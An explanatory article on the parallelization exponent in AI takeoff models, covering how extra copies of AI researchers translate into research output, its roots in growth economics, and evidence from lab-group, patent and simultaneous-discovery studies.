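# The Parallelization Exponent: How AI Takeoff Models Convert Copies of AI Researchers into Research Output

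## What is the parallelization exponent?

Models of AI takeoff forecast how fast AI would improve once AI systems do the research that improves AI. These models need a rule for converting the number of AI researchers into an amount of research. Most raise the number of researchers to a fixed power, usually below 1. That power is the parallelization exponent, usually written as λ (lambda).

Suppose a company replaces its 1,000 human researchers with 100,000 copies of an AI model, where a copy is one running instance that does research work. Each copy has the same skill as the average human researcher and works at the same speed, so the company now has 100 times the workforce. If the work divides perfectly, research goes 100 times faster. If the parallelization exponent, λ, is 0.5, it goes 10 times faster, and if λ is 0.3, only about four times faster. A decade's worth of research would take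 one year at 10 times the original pace and two and a half years at four times.

### How compute sets the number of copies

A company has to hire human researchers one by one, but once it has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its chips can support. The number of copies equals the compute the company sets aside for them divided by the compute each copy needs.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how many copies of an AI researcher the fictional leading company could run in AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress. They assumed that in 2027 the company has computing power equal to about 10 million Nvidia H100 chips and uses 5% of it to run AI researchers. Given their guesses about the model's size, that 5% runs 200,000 copies, or one for every 2.5 chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* estimates about a million copies on 6% of the company's compute, after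 a year of better algorithms and with chips that specialize in running models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's actual stock at the end of 2025 was equal to about 1.7 million H100s. At 2.5 chips per copy, 5% of that would run 34,000 copies.

These counts are uncertain. One common method divides a company's computing power by a rough estimate of the human brain's. In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, that method gives around 100,000 workers for OpenAI, about 500 times fewer than Epoch's own estimate.

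### Why research does not scale with headcount

If a factory owner doubles the workers, machines, land and materials, output at least doubles, because the owner can always do the same thing twice. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that research has no such guarantee. If two teams write the same paper, the second adds almost nothing, since everyone can already use the idea in the first. Extra researchers help only to the extent that the work can be split into different useful parts, done at the same time, and then combined.

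Duplication is the most obvious reason that adding researchers might not increase output proportionally. A reader commenting on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025), a thought experiment about AI companies with faster and slower staff, worried that 1,000 research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over. The same reader expected the work of managing the groups and combining their results to grow faster than the number of groups. This coordination problem arises even when no two researchers are doing the same thing, because a million AI researchers have to spend some of their effort learning of each other's results and spreading themselves over the promising directions.

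Some steps also have to wait for earlier ones, which Kokotajlo and Lifland illustrate with the old line that nine women can't make a baby in a month. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. However many of today's engineers work on it with today's tools, they will not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. In AI research, a training run is a long chain of computations, each of which needs the result of the one before. More chips let a company run more chains at once, but beyond a point they do not shorten any one chain.

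When researchers duplicate or obstruct each other's work, some of their effort is wasted. Economists call this loss the stepping-on-toes effect, while people who model AI takeoff more often call it the parallelization penalty.

### The formula

The exponent packs all of these losses into one number:

**relative research output = (relative number of copies)^λ**

"Relative" means compared with some starting point, such as the company's 1,000 human researchers. Everything else stays fixed, including each researcher's skill and speed, the compute for experiments, and the state of the technology.

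| Times as many copies | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.2 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 | 4 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 32 | 126 | 1,000 |

In each column, a tenfold increase in copies multiplies output by the same factor, however many copies the company starts with. To double its output, a company needs four times the copies if λ is 0.5 and ten times if λ is 0.3. Output per copy falls as the workforce grows. With λ at 0.5, each of the 100,000 copies contributes on average a tenth of what each of the 1,000 humans did. Total output still rises with every copy added. Trammell finds it implausible that the formula has no upper limit.

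A low exponent also makes the exact number of copies matter less. If a forecaster's count is off by a factor of 500, the forecast of research output is off by a factor of 22 when λ is 0.5, and by about 6 when λ is 0.3. For large workforces, an error in λ can easily be worse. With 1,000 times as many copies, moving λ from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the forecast sixteenfold.

In economics, λ is an elasticity, which is the percentage by which an output changes when one input grows by 1% and the others stay fixed. A workforce that is 1% larger produces about λ% more research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the elasticity of a power function is the same everywhere and equals the exponent. In general, an elasticity can vary from point to point, and the paper does not assume that this one is constant.

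### Average and marginal exponents

If the elasticity changes, λ can mean either a marginal or an average exponent. The marginal exponent describes how output responds when a company adds a few more copies to its existing workforce. The average exponent describes a whole jump from one number of copies to another, and equals the logarithm of the ratio of outputs divided by the logarithm of the ratio of copies.

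Suppose the company grows from 1,000 researchers to 10,000 with an exponent of 0.7, so output rises fivefold. It then grows from 10,000 to 100,000 with an exponent of 0.3, so output only doubles. Output has risen tenfold over a hundredfold increase in researchers, which makes the average exponent 0.5. But a manager deciding whether to buy chips for another 1,000 copies should use 0.3, the exponent for the latest step.

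*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a reason to expect such a decline. A fast-growing population of AI researchers could spread out over the tasks that are easiest to divide, and would then be left with tasks that are harder and harder to divide.

The range of workforce sizes an exponent covers also affects which values sound reasonable. If an exponent of 0.4 applies all the way up from a single researcher, a staff of 1,000 produces only as much as one average researcher working 16 times as fast, which is hard to believe of any serious AI company. If it applies only to growth from 100 researchers to 1,000, the larger staff produces as much as the smaller one working 2.5 times as fast, which is much more plausible. So people who disagree about whether 0.4 is too low may really disagree about the range it covers.

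### When the "penalty" is the exponent

Some models call the exponent itself the "parallelization penalty", so a smaller number means a harsher penalty, with 0.7 being mild and 0.3 harsh. *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023*, a critique of Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff, argues that an "increased" penalty, which lowers the exponent from 0.7 to 0.1, would add five years to the model's timeline. With 100 times as many researchers, output would be 1.6 times as high at an exponent of 0.1, compared with 25 times as high at 0.7.

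### Effects that look like a low exponent

A low λ would explain why a research field that doubles its workforce progresses much less than twice as fast. Several other things would also explain it, and they have different consequences for a company with a great many copies of AI researchers.

Ideas get harder to find as a technology advances, because researchers use up the easier improvements and each further gain takes more work. Models of growth give this effect its own parameter, β, separate from the parallelization exponent, λ. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* distinguishes them by time. λ covers the returns to research effort at a given instant, while β covers how those returns change as the technology improves. If a company keeps exactly 100,000 copies of an AI researcher for five years, its progress may well slow down, but λ cannot be the cause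 because the number of copies has not changed.

The two effects are hard to separate in historical data because the number of researchers usually grew while the technology advanced. Trammell suggests an experiment to separate them, in which increasingly large teams of AI agents would work on the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and their progress would be compared after the same amount of time. The teams would all start from the same technology, so differences in their progress would mostly come from working in parallel. Teams that got further would still face harder problems by the end, and the experiment would have to account for that.

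A shortage of experiment compute can look the same from outside. Experiment compute is the computing power a company uses to run research experiments, as distinct from the computing power that runs the copies. Both draw on the same chips, but Cunningham and colleagues treat them as separate inputs. They cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. They found no data on the share that labs use to run AI models as researchers.

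How much a shortage of experiment compute slows research depends on how well thought can replace experiments. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, who also works on AI forecasting, that research speed is roughly proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. Labor here means serial-equivalent labor, after any loss from working in parallel. If a company's workforce grows 100-fold while its experiment compute stays fixed, research speeds up only about 13 times, even if the copies work together perfectly (λ = 1). If λ is 0.5, it speeds up about 3.5 times. Someone who estimated λ from headcount and research speed alone would get 0.55 in the first case and 0.275 in the second, both too low. The error matters because a company can relieve a compute shortage with more chips for experiments, but needs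 better coordination to reduce duplicated work.

Researcher quality is the remaining source of confusion. The formula assumes that average skill stays the same as a workforce grows, which is rarely true of human workforces. A company that expands a hundredfold will probably have hired the best people early, so its average researcher gets worse and output per head falls for a reason unrelated to parallel work. Copies of one model are equally skilled, so an estimate of λ from human hiring that ignores this decline will be too low for AI.

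Researcher quality can just as easily have the opposite effect. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone in their company were as good as the best person there rather than the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. The sample is small and comes from the forecasters' own circle, but if the true figure is close to that, replacing median researchers with copies of the best one would speed up research as much as a 39-fold increase in headcount with λ at 0.5.

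### Serial speed and the progress multiplier

The discussion so far assumes that each copy works at human speed, but AI copies may work much faster. λ does not apply to serial speed, which is the pace of a single copy. One commenter on the *Review Report* gave the example of an AI assistant that does all the coding in a field where coding takes up half of the research cycle. The researchers then work twice as fast, but there are no more of them than before, so they don't duplicate more of each other's work. Leaving experiment compute aside, research output is proportional to serial speed times N^λ, where N is the number of copies.

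When λ is below 1, making the copies faster therefore raises output more than increasing their number by the same factor. A comment on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* estimates that, at a pessimistic exponent of 0.4, having 50 times as many workers is equivalent to making the existing workers about 5 times as fast. Making them 50 times as fast would multiply output by 50. If a company could run half as many copies at twice the speed on the same chips, its output would rise 41% with λ at 0.5. Hardware limits this trade, though. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected most of their 200,000 copies to run at about 400 tokens (word fragments) per second, with only a small number of specialized chips able to reach 2,000.

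The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than it would with human researchers alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it by asking how many weeks of work without AI would match one week with it, if neither side could greatly increase its compute. If the answer is five weeks, the multiplier is 5. The multiplier depends on serial speed, the number of copies, their quality and the supply of experiment compute, so λ can't be inferred from it without first knowing these other factors.

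Kwa's figures for Anthropic show that the measures can differ widely even before any of this work is fully automated. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI sped up nothing else, each researcher's output has risen by a factor of about 2.8. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, that makes research as a whole only about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa's own central estimate for the individual researcher is around 2.5, slightly below the 2.8 calculated here.

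Of two competing AI developers, the leader is the one with more computing power and the follower is the one with less. The compute ratio R is the leader's computing power divided by the follower's. If both run the same model at the same speed and on the same share of their chips, the leader has R times as many copies and gets R^λ times as much out of its research labor. With four times the compute and λ at 0.5, the leader gets twice as much.

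## Where does the exponent come from in growth economics?

The parallelization exponent comes from models of long-run economic growth, in which the researchers are people and their output is the technology of a whole economy. Economists introduced the exponent in the 1990s, alongside a second parameter that mattered more for the puzzle they were trying to solve. This is one reason the exponent's value is still so uncertain.

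### Growth in proportion to the number of researchers

Idea-based growth models treat technology as a stock of ideas that researchers add to. Economists usually measure it by total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labor and capital. In the early models of Paul Romer (1990) and of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt (1992), technology grows in proportion to the number of researchers:

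**(dA/dt) / A = k × S**

A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers, and k is a constant. dA/dt is the amount by which A rises per year, so the left side is the growth rate of A. If 100,000 researchers raise A by 1% this year, the same number will raise it by 1% every year after, and 200,000 would raise it by 2%. A government that permanently doubles the number of researchers therefore permanently doubles the growth rate.

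Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that data from industrialized countries contradict this prediction. The 2017 working paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* reports that US research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s. Under the proportional equation, productivity growth should also have risen 23-fold, but it fell somewhat.

An exponent below 1 on the number of researchers does not solve this problem. With an exponent of 0.75, a 23-fold increase in researchers should still have made growth about 10 times faster, and even with an exponent of 0.25, growth should have more than doubled. Something else must have been holding growth back as research effort rose.

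### Jones's equation

Jones's answer was that the difficulty of research can change as technology advances. In the notation of takeoff models, the equation is:

**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × S^λ**

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". S^λ is the number of researchers raised to the parallelization exponent, as in the formula for AI copies. A^(1−β) represents how existing technology affects the search for new technology. Earlier discoveries give researchers better tools and concepts, but they also leave harder ones to find. Economists call these effects "standing on shoulders" and "fishing out", and β reflects their net result.

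If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers raises technology by the same percentage every year, as in the early models. If β is 1, they add the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage falls. If β is above 1, the absolute amount also shrinks. With β at 2.4, a value often used for the whole economy, doubling the technology level cuts the growth rate to about a fifth unless the number of researchers rises.

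The early models are the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0. Jones reconciled steady growth with a rising number of researchers by changing β.

### Why economists put λ below 1

Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, asked whether a market economy spends too much or too little on research. λ mattered to this question because duplicated work is a reason to spend less. They gave two causes for the stepping-on-toes effect. Two researchers working independently may discover the same improvement in inkjet printing, or companies may knowingly run parallel projects because the first to finish gets the patent.

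In their model, no single company notices the loss. Each firm expects doubling its research spending to double its discoveries, and does not account for the discoveries its rivals would have made anyway. This matters when applying an economy-wide λ to a single AI developer, because copies working for the same company have no reason to race each other for patents, though they can still duplicate each other's work by accident.

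Jones and Williams also calculated a rough lower bound for λ. Because λ is an elasticity, it equals the return on an extra dollar of research divided by the average return on all research dollars. They put the return on an extra dollar at 30% a year, a low estimate from studies that compare research spending and productivity growth across industries. To find the average return, they used figures for American industry, which spent at least 2.2% of output on research while productivity grew 1.25% a year. This gives an average return of at most 57%, so λ is at least 30/57, or about 0.5.

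The bound depends on what counts as research. With total US research spending, including the government's, at 3.1% of output, the same calculation gives 0.74. The 30% may also be too high, because an industry with unusually good opportunities may both spend more on research and grow faster, which would make research look more productive than it is and raise the estimate of λ. Jones and Williams acknowledged that such problems can bias the studies, and they reported results for the full range of λ from 0 to 1 instead of enforcing the bound.

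Samuel Kortum had estimated a similar parameter from patent data and got a lower value, about 0.2. Jones and Williams doubted that his figure applied to their model, and they distrusted the data because patent counts showed no clear trend for most of the 20th century. Nancy Stokey, who had done a similar exercise in 1995, didn't choose a single value because she found little in the literature to settle it. If an AI company had 1,000 times as many researchers, its research would go about four times faster with an exponent of 0.2 and about 32 times faster with an exponent of 0.5.

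### The steady state

Jones's equation implies that economists can learn very little about λ alone from steady long-run growth, even with many decades of data on both productivity and research spending.

Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of technology, g_A, which is proportional to A^(−β) × S^λ. When a quantity is a product of powers, its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of the parts, each multiplied by its exponent. So the growth rate g_A itself changes at this rate:

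**growth rate of g_A = λ × g_S − β × g_A**

Here g_S is the growth rate of the number of researchers. Additional researchers speed technology up, and the increasing difficulty of ideas slows it down. In a steady state the two effects cancel and g_A stays constant, so the right side is zero and:

**g_A = (λ / β) × g_S**

An economy tends toward this rate by itself. If technology grows faster, ideas get harder to find more quickly than the growing supply of researchers can offset, so growth slows. If technology grows more slowly, the opposite happens and growth picks up.

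In Jones's model, a research subsidy that permanently doubles the number of researchers therefore speeds up growth only for a while. The growth rate then drifts back to where it was, though technology stays at a higher level than it would otherwise have reached. Long-run growth depends on population growth, because a country cannot keep raising the share of its people who do research.

### The same trend from different exponents

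The steady-state formula contains λ and β only as a ratio. When A stands for AI software, this ratio is the returns to software research, r, which determines whether progress accelerates in later takeoff models. Researchers can estimate the ratio from a long period of steady growth, but any λ will fit the data if β is scaled to match.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4 for the economy as a whole. The ratio λ/β is 0.3125, so if the number of researchers grows 4% a year, technology grows 1.25% a year. A λ of 0.25 with a β of 0.8 has the same ratio and fits that trend equally well.

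The two pairs give very different answers if the number of researchers suddenly jumps a thousandfold and then goes back to growing 4% a year:

| | λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 | λ = 0.25, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth before the jump | 1.25% a year | 1.25% a year |
| Speedup right after the jump | 178 times | 5.6 times |
| Time until technology is twice as advanced as it would have been without the jump | 10 months | 17.5 years |
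| Level that technology eventually approaches, compared with no jump | 8.7 times | 8.7 times |
| Increase in researchers needed for an immediate tenfold speedup | 21.5 times | 10,000 times |

Technology eventually reaches the same level with either pair. With λ at 0.25, the speedup is much smaller, but it lasts longer because ideas get harder to find much more slowly. The ratio determines how much a larger research workforce eventually advances technology, and λ determines how much of that progress comes early. AI takeoff forecasters mainly want to know about timing, and here the difference is between ten months and 17.5 years.

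Jones and Williams's own results contain the same ambiguity. They fitted their model to US data with λ at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and each value required a different effect of existing technology. Converted into β, those effects run from 0.14 to 0.54, with the ratio of λ to β at about 1.84 every time. (Their β is not comparable with the 2.4 above, because they measured technology by the number of product designs instead of by TFP.)

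The choice also affects the main forecast in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. In the paper's conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold every year for ten years after AI matches human researchers, a total increase of about ten million times. The paper calculates that this would produce more than 300 years' worth of progress. Solving the equation in continuous time gives about 280 years with the paper's values, and about 86 years with λ at 0.25 and β at 0.8. Making 86 years' worth of progress in a decade would still be extraordinary, but it would fall short of a century's worth even before any delays from physical experiments.

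*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes a more extreme possibility, in which λ and β are both close to zero. Adding researchers then hardly speeds up technological progress, and ideas hardly get harder to find. Growth stays roughly constant while the number of researchers climbs, as in the American data. A thousandfold increase in researchers would have almost no effect at first.

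Some forecasts can avoid the problem because they don't need a separate value for λ. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use Jones's equation to estimate how slower growth in computing power would delay AI progress. They replace the number of researchers with experiment compute, so their λ measures returns to compute rather than headcount. They estimate that, because compute has been growing so fast, algorithmic progress settles toward its steady rate with a half-life of only months. They can therefore treat progress as already at that rate, and past trends are enough for their forecast.

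The human economy adjusts far more slowly. If the number of researchers grows 4% a year, a small gap between actual growth and its steady rate takes about 23 years to halve when λ is 0.75, and about 69 years when λ is 0.25. In principle, an economist could estimate λ from this speed, but would need many decades of data in which nothing else disturbed growth.

### What Bloom and colleagues measured

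The best-known estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They define research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. They calculate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average earnings of college-educated men, so a dollar spent on lab equipment counts as the amount of skilled labor it could have bought.

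In the 2017 version of their paper, Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in the whole US economy had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. A factor of 23 came from the growth in research effort, and the rest from slower productivity growth. Research productivity also fell in most of the narrower fields they examined. For instance, doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

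"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of technology. For the whole economy, research productivity fell about 5% a year while technology grew 1.5%, which gives a β above 3. For computer chips, research productivity fell about 7% a year while chip density grew 35%, which gives a β of only 0.2. Chip research became harder quickly, but chip density grew so fast that research became only a little harder with each doubling.

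All of these figures assume that λ is 1. Bloom and colleagues gave several reasons for leaving the stepping-on-toes effect out:

- Their measure of research effort already allows for less talented recruits, who earn less and so add less to spending.
- A lower λ would change the size of the decline in research productivity but not its direction. They note that even halving the growth of research effort would leave a clear decline.
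- Duplication may be worse when research effort doubles within a year than when it grows gradually, so the short-run and long-run values of λ may differ.
- Economists had not agreed on a value. One had even considered a λ above 1, in case researchers benefit from having more colleagues.

These are good reasons for a study of whether ideas are getting harder to find, but they are not evidence that λ is close to 1. The study does not estimate λ.

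As a check, Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculations with an example value of 0.75 for λ. Their estimate of the decline in economy-wide research productivity fell from 5.3% to 4.1% a year. In the later figures that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, the same change lowers β from 3.1 to 2.4, which leaves the ratio of λ to β almost unchanged at about 0.3.

The 0.75 in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* comes from this robustness check, where it was an illustrative value. MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite Jones and Williams's evidence that λ is above 0.5. They describe the resulting estimate, that 100 times the research effort gives about 30 times the speed, as conservative.

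The interpretation of β is also open to dispute. Some economists had argued that a growing economy spreads its researchers over more products, so research on each product stays as productive as before. Bloom and colleagues studied individual crops, chips and diseases largely to test this idea, and found that research productivity had declined in most cases. They also mention that companies may have shifted toward research that protects their market position, or that cuts in basic research may have hurt productivity. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes that a shortage of good ideas explains the trend. If part of the decline has other causes, a β calculated from it overstates how quickly ideas run out.

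### What could separate λ from β

A sudden change in research effort would separate λ from β, much as Trammell's proposed experiment with teams of AI agents would. Technology is at nearly the same level right after the change, so λ determines how much the speed of progress immediately changes. If the number of researchers rose tenfold and progress immediately became 3.2 times faster, λ would be about 0.5 whatever the value of β.

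The change in the number of researchers would need a cause unrelated to research. If a government hires thousands of scientists because a field looks promising, some of the progress that follows will be due to the field's promise rather than the hiring. Changes caused by migration or war come closer to meeting this requirement. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite one study of German Jewish émigrés' effect on invention in the United States and another of the productivity of American mathematicians. They use both as suggestive evidence that more researchers produce more research, but take their value of λ from elsewhere. Even when migration has a cause unrelated to research, it changes more than the number of researchers, because the newcomers bring different training and ideas.

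Other researchers have estimated the returns to research inputs and the effect of existing ideas separately. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites one meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs and another that found only weakly diminishing returns to the stock of ideas. Taken at face value, these results imply a low λ and a low β, closer to λ = 0.25 and β = 0.8 than to λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. But combining them is risky because the two meta-analyses pool different sets of estimates.

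An estimate from a sudden change would also give the short-run λ. The short-run λ is probably the right one for takeoff models, since an AI company could add a huge number of copies within months, leaving little time to reorganize their work. But an estimate from human research would include the decline in average ability as more people are hired, which copies of one model avoid.

Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that that decline accounts for about half of the apparent stepping-on-toes effect. If removing that half closes half of the gap between λ and 1, a λ of 0.75 becomes about 0.88, and a λ of 0.25 becomes about 0.63. Trammell and Korinek report that correcting for ability also raises the estimated ratio of λ to β from about one third to three fifths. This is hard to reconcile with Bloom and colleagues' view that wages already account for differences in talent, because if wages did so fully,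 there should be little left to correct.

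## What do studies of research teams and duplicated work show?

Aggregate growth data do not determine λ, but other studies estimate it by comparing research groups of different sizes or counting how often researchers duplicate each other's work. Their estimates run from about 0.3 to above 1. Much of the spread comes from differences in how the studies define workforce and output.

### Laboratory groups

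Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, emailed 2,849 lead scientists in British biology departments and asked how many people worked for them. The 398 who gave usable answers had groups of 1 to 31 people, with a mean of 7.3. The researchers counted the papers each leader had published in the previous five years and regressed the log of paper count on the log of group size. The slope was 0.57, with a standard error of 0.06.

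The slope of such a regression is the exponent, so the implied λ is 0.57, with a 95% range of about 0.45 to 0.69. A group twice as large published about 1.5 times as many papers (2^0.57). Papers from larger groups also received slightly more citations each, with an exponent of 0.12. Total citations equal the number of papers times the citations per paper, so the exponents add, and total citations rose with group size to the power of about 0.69.

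Cook and colleagues doubted that the larger groups were inefficient. When they fitted a straight line to the raw numbers, they got:

**papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × (group members other than the leader)**

Curved models fit the data no better than a straight line. Each extra member came with about 1.9 more papers, whether the group was small or large. Papers per member fell as groups grew because every group had just one leader, who accounted for about ten papers. If every AI copy can do a leader's work, this cause of diminishing returns disappears.

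*AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) models a different way for a single leader to hold a group back. The leader divides a fixed amount of attention among projects, and each project needs both attention and work. If work doubles while attention stays the same, output less than doubles. Fourie assumes rather than measures an exponent between 0.4 and 0.8 for this effect. In the model, adding a second leader with an equally large staff would double output, so the loss comes from relying on one leader. An AI company could copy the leader as easily as the staff.

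The exponent also depends on whether input is measured in people or spending. Cook and colleagues calculated that the exponent on spending is 1.0 if each member other than the leader costs a fifth as much as the leader, and 1.5 if each costs a tenth as much. The same groups could therefore show diminishing returns by one measure but not the other.

None of this isolates the effect of adding people. Productive scientists win grants and hire more staff, so large groups are partly the result of past success, and this would make the estimated exponent too high. Group size explained less than 20% of the variation in papers. Counting papers also gives minor and major results the same weight.

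Other studies of research groups disagree even about whether λ is below 1. The review *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* covers 12 papers on research teams that each reached a single overall conclusion. Three found diminishing returns, three found increasing returns, three found constant returns, two found that productivity peaked at a medium size, and one was unclear. Of 13 papers on whole universities or institutes, nine found increasing returns.

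### Large and small teams

Larger teams may also do a different kind of research. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017; revised version in *Nature*, 2019) scored more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects on a disruption index from −1 to 1. A paper scores high if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, and low if they usually cite both.

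Wu and colleagues found that as teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Part of the difference arises because different scientists work in teams of different sizes. In comparisons of papers by the same author that controlled for content, nearly two thirds of the effect remained.

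Two papers from October 2026 dispute the result. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, attribute it to the length of reference lists. Larger teams cite more references, and when a paper has more references, a later paper that cites it is more likely to cite one of them too. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their lists were as short as those of solo authors. Disruption then rose with team size, as it did under a new index that compares a paper with its references one at a time and averages the scores.

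Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, reply that the new index can barely detect work that builds on earlier discoveries. It gives positive scores to 106 of the 107 Nobel Prize-winning papers that the old index scores as negative. They also found that, among papers with equally long reference lists, multi-author papers were still more likely than solo papers to be in the 5% that most strongly developed existing work. This comparison is a more direct control than deleting references, but it covers only the developing end of the scale.

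Whichever side is right, the disruption index does not measure how much research a given number of people produce, so it does not imply a value of λ. The citation results don't determine λ either, because author lists do not record how much time each person spent. Ten-person teams were about 50% more likely than solo authors to write a highly cited paper. If each of the ten spent as much time on the paper as a solo author would, the team used ten times the labor and the exponent is log 1.5 / log 10, or 0.18. If each spent only a fifth as much time, the team used twice the labor and the exponent is log 1.5 / log 2, or 0.58.

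### Patents and research spending

Patents allow comparisons between companies with vastly different research budgets. These comparisons measure input by spending, which covers equipment as well as staff. Takeoff models usually need an exponent for adding researchers while experiment compute stays fixed, and that exponent should be lower than the one for the whole budget.

Economists have estimated the exponent, λ, in two ways. John Bound and colleagues (1984) compared different American manufacturers in 1976. Jerry Hausman and colleagues (1984) and Bronwyn Hall and colleagues (1986) followed the same firms over time. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) also follows firms over time, using Census records for a much larger set of US firms. In each case, the implied λ is the elasticity of patents with respect to research spending.

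| Study | Firms | Implied λ | Patents after doubling spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound and colleagues | 1,015 firms spending under $2 million | 0.44 | 1.4 times |
| Bound and colleagues | 483 firms spending more | 0.8–1.04 | 1.7–2.1 times |
| Hausman and colleagues | 128 firms over time, 1968–1974 | 0.31–0.35 | 1.2–1.3 times |
| Hall and colleagues | The same firms over time | 0.3–0.6 | 1.2–1.5 times |
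| Fort and colleagues | US firms over time, 1977–1981 | 0.26 | 1.2 times |
| Fort and colleagues | US firms over time, 2012–2016 | 0.48 | 1.4 times |

The low value for small firms in the 1976 comparison is probably misleading. The sample included only publicly traded firms, which were about two thirds of large manufacturers but under 1% of small ones. Small firms that reach the stock market tend to be unusually successful, so small budgets look more productive than they are. Small firms also do more informal research that doesn't appear in their reported spending.

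Studies that follow the same firms over time avoid that problem, but noise in research spending pushes their estimated exponent toward zero. A firm's research budget changes from year to year for reasons that have little to do with patentable inventions, such as the cost of developing an existing product. Running the regression in reverse, to estimate how much spending changes when patents change, provides a check. For firms over time, 1% more patents goes with only 0.1–0.2% more spending, which implies an exponent of 5 to 10. If noise is the only problem, the true value lies between 0.3 and 10, a range too wide to be of much use. For the larger firms in 1976, the reverse regression gives an exponent of 1/0.76, or about 1.3, so constant returns remain plausible.

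Fort and colleagues do not interpret their estimates as causal either, since a promising technology can raise both spending and patents. Their exponent also nearly doubled over four decades, which calls for caution because the increase may reflect changes in who patents and why. Manufacturers' share of US patents fell from more than half in the 1970s to less than a third in the 2010s.

National totals give even more erratic estimates of λ. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994) found that the number of research scientists and engineers in American industry had grown dramatically since 1957, while Americans' annual patents stayed roughly flat. Estimating λ from those two trends alone would give a value near zero. Kortum attributed the flat trend entirely to ideas getting harder to find. In his model, doubling the researchers at any moment doubles the patents,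 so λ is 1.

The trend changed after 1977. Among the firms in the surveys Fort and colleagues used, real research spending rose about 2.9-fold while patents per dollar rose by half. Patents therefore rose about 4.4-fold, which gives a naive exponent of log 4.4 / log 2.9, or roughly 1.4. Changes in technology and in firms' reasons for patenting are more likely explanations than an implausible jump in the returns to parallel work, from almost none to more than proportional.

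Patent counts also miss most of the variation in the value of inventions. European renewal records suggest that 5–10% of patents account for half the total value of patent rights. An exponent for the number of patents may therefore differ considerably from an exponent for the progress they represent.

### Simultaneous discovery

Duplicated discoveries give more direct evidence of the stepping-on-toes effect. The sociologist Robert Merton (1961) examined 264 "multiples", discoveries that two or more scientists had made independently. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four, and the rest had between five and nine.

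In a simple model, such counts can be converted into λ. Suppose researchers choose problems independently, and a random 1% of them leave. About 1% of the discoveries that only one person would have made disappear. Nearly all the discoveries with two or more discoverers survive, because someone else still makes them. The percentage loss in discoveries is therefore about 1% times the share with a single discoverer, and so:

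**λ = share of discoveries with exactly one discoverer**

If 70% of a field's discoveries have one discoverer, λ is 0.7.

Merton's list leaves out discoveries with a single discoverer, so it does not give this share directly. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price (1963) pointed out that Merton's counts resemble what would happen if 1,000 blindfolded people each reached for one of 1,000 apples. On average, 184 apples would have two people reaching for them, 61 would have three and 15 would have four. Another 368 would have exactly one. In total, people would reach for 632 different apples, so the implied λ is 368/632, or 0.58.

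That is very close to the figure for British biology groups, but the agreement means little. The number of single discoveries comes entirely from the model. Merton's cases are mostly famous ones, and historians notice a famous duplicate more easily than an obscure one. Scientists also read each other's work and avoid crowded problems, which blindfolded people can't do. But the list leaves out scientists who duplicated a rival's work and abandoned the project after seeing the rival's paper.

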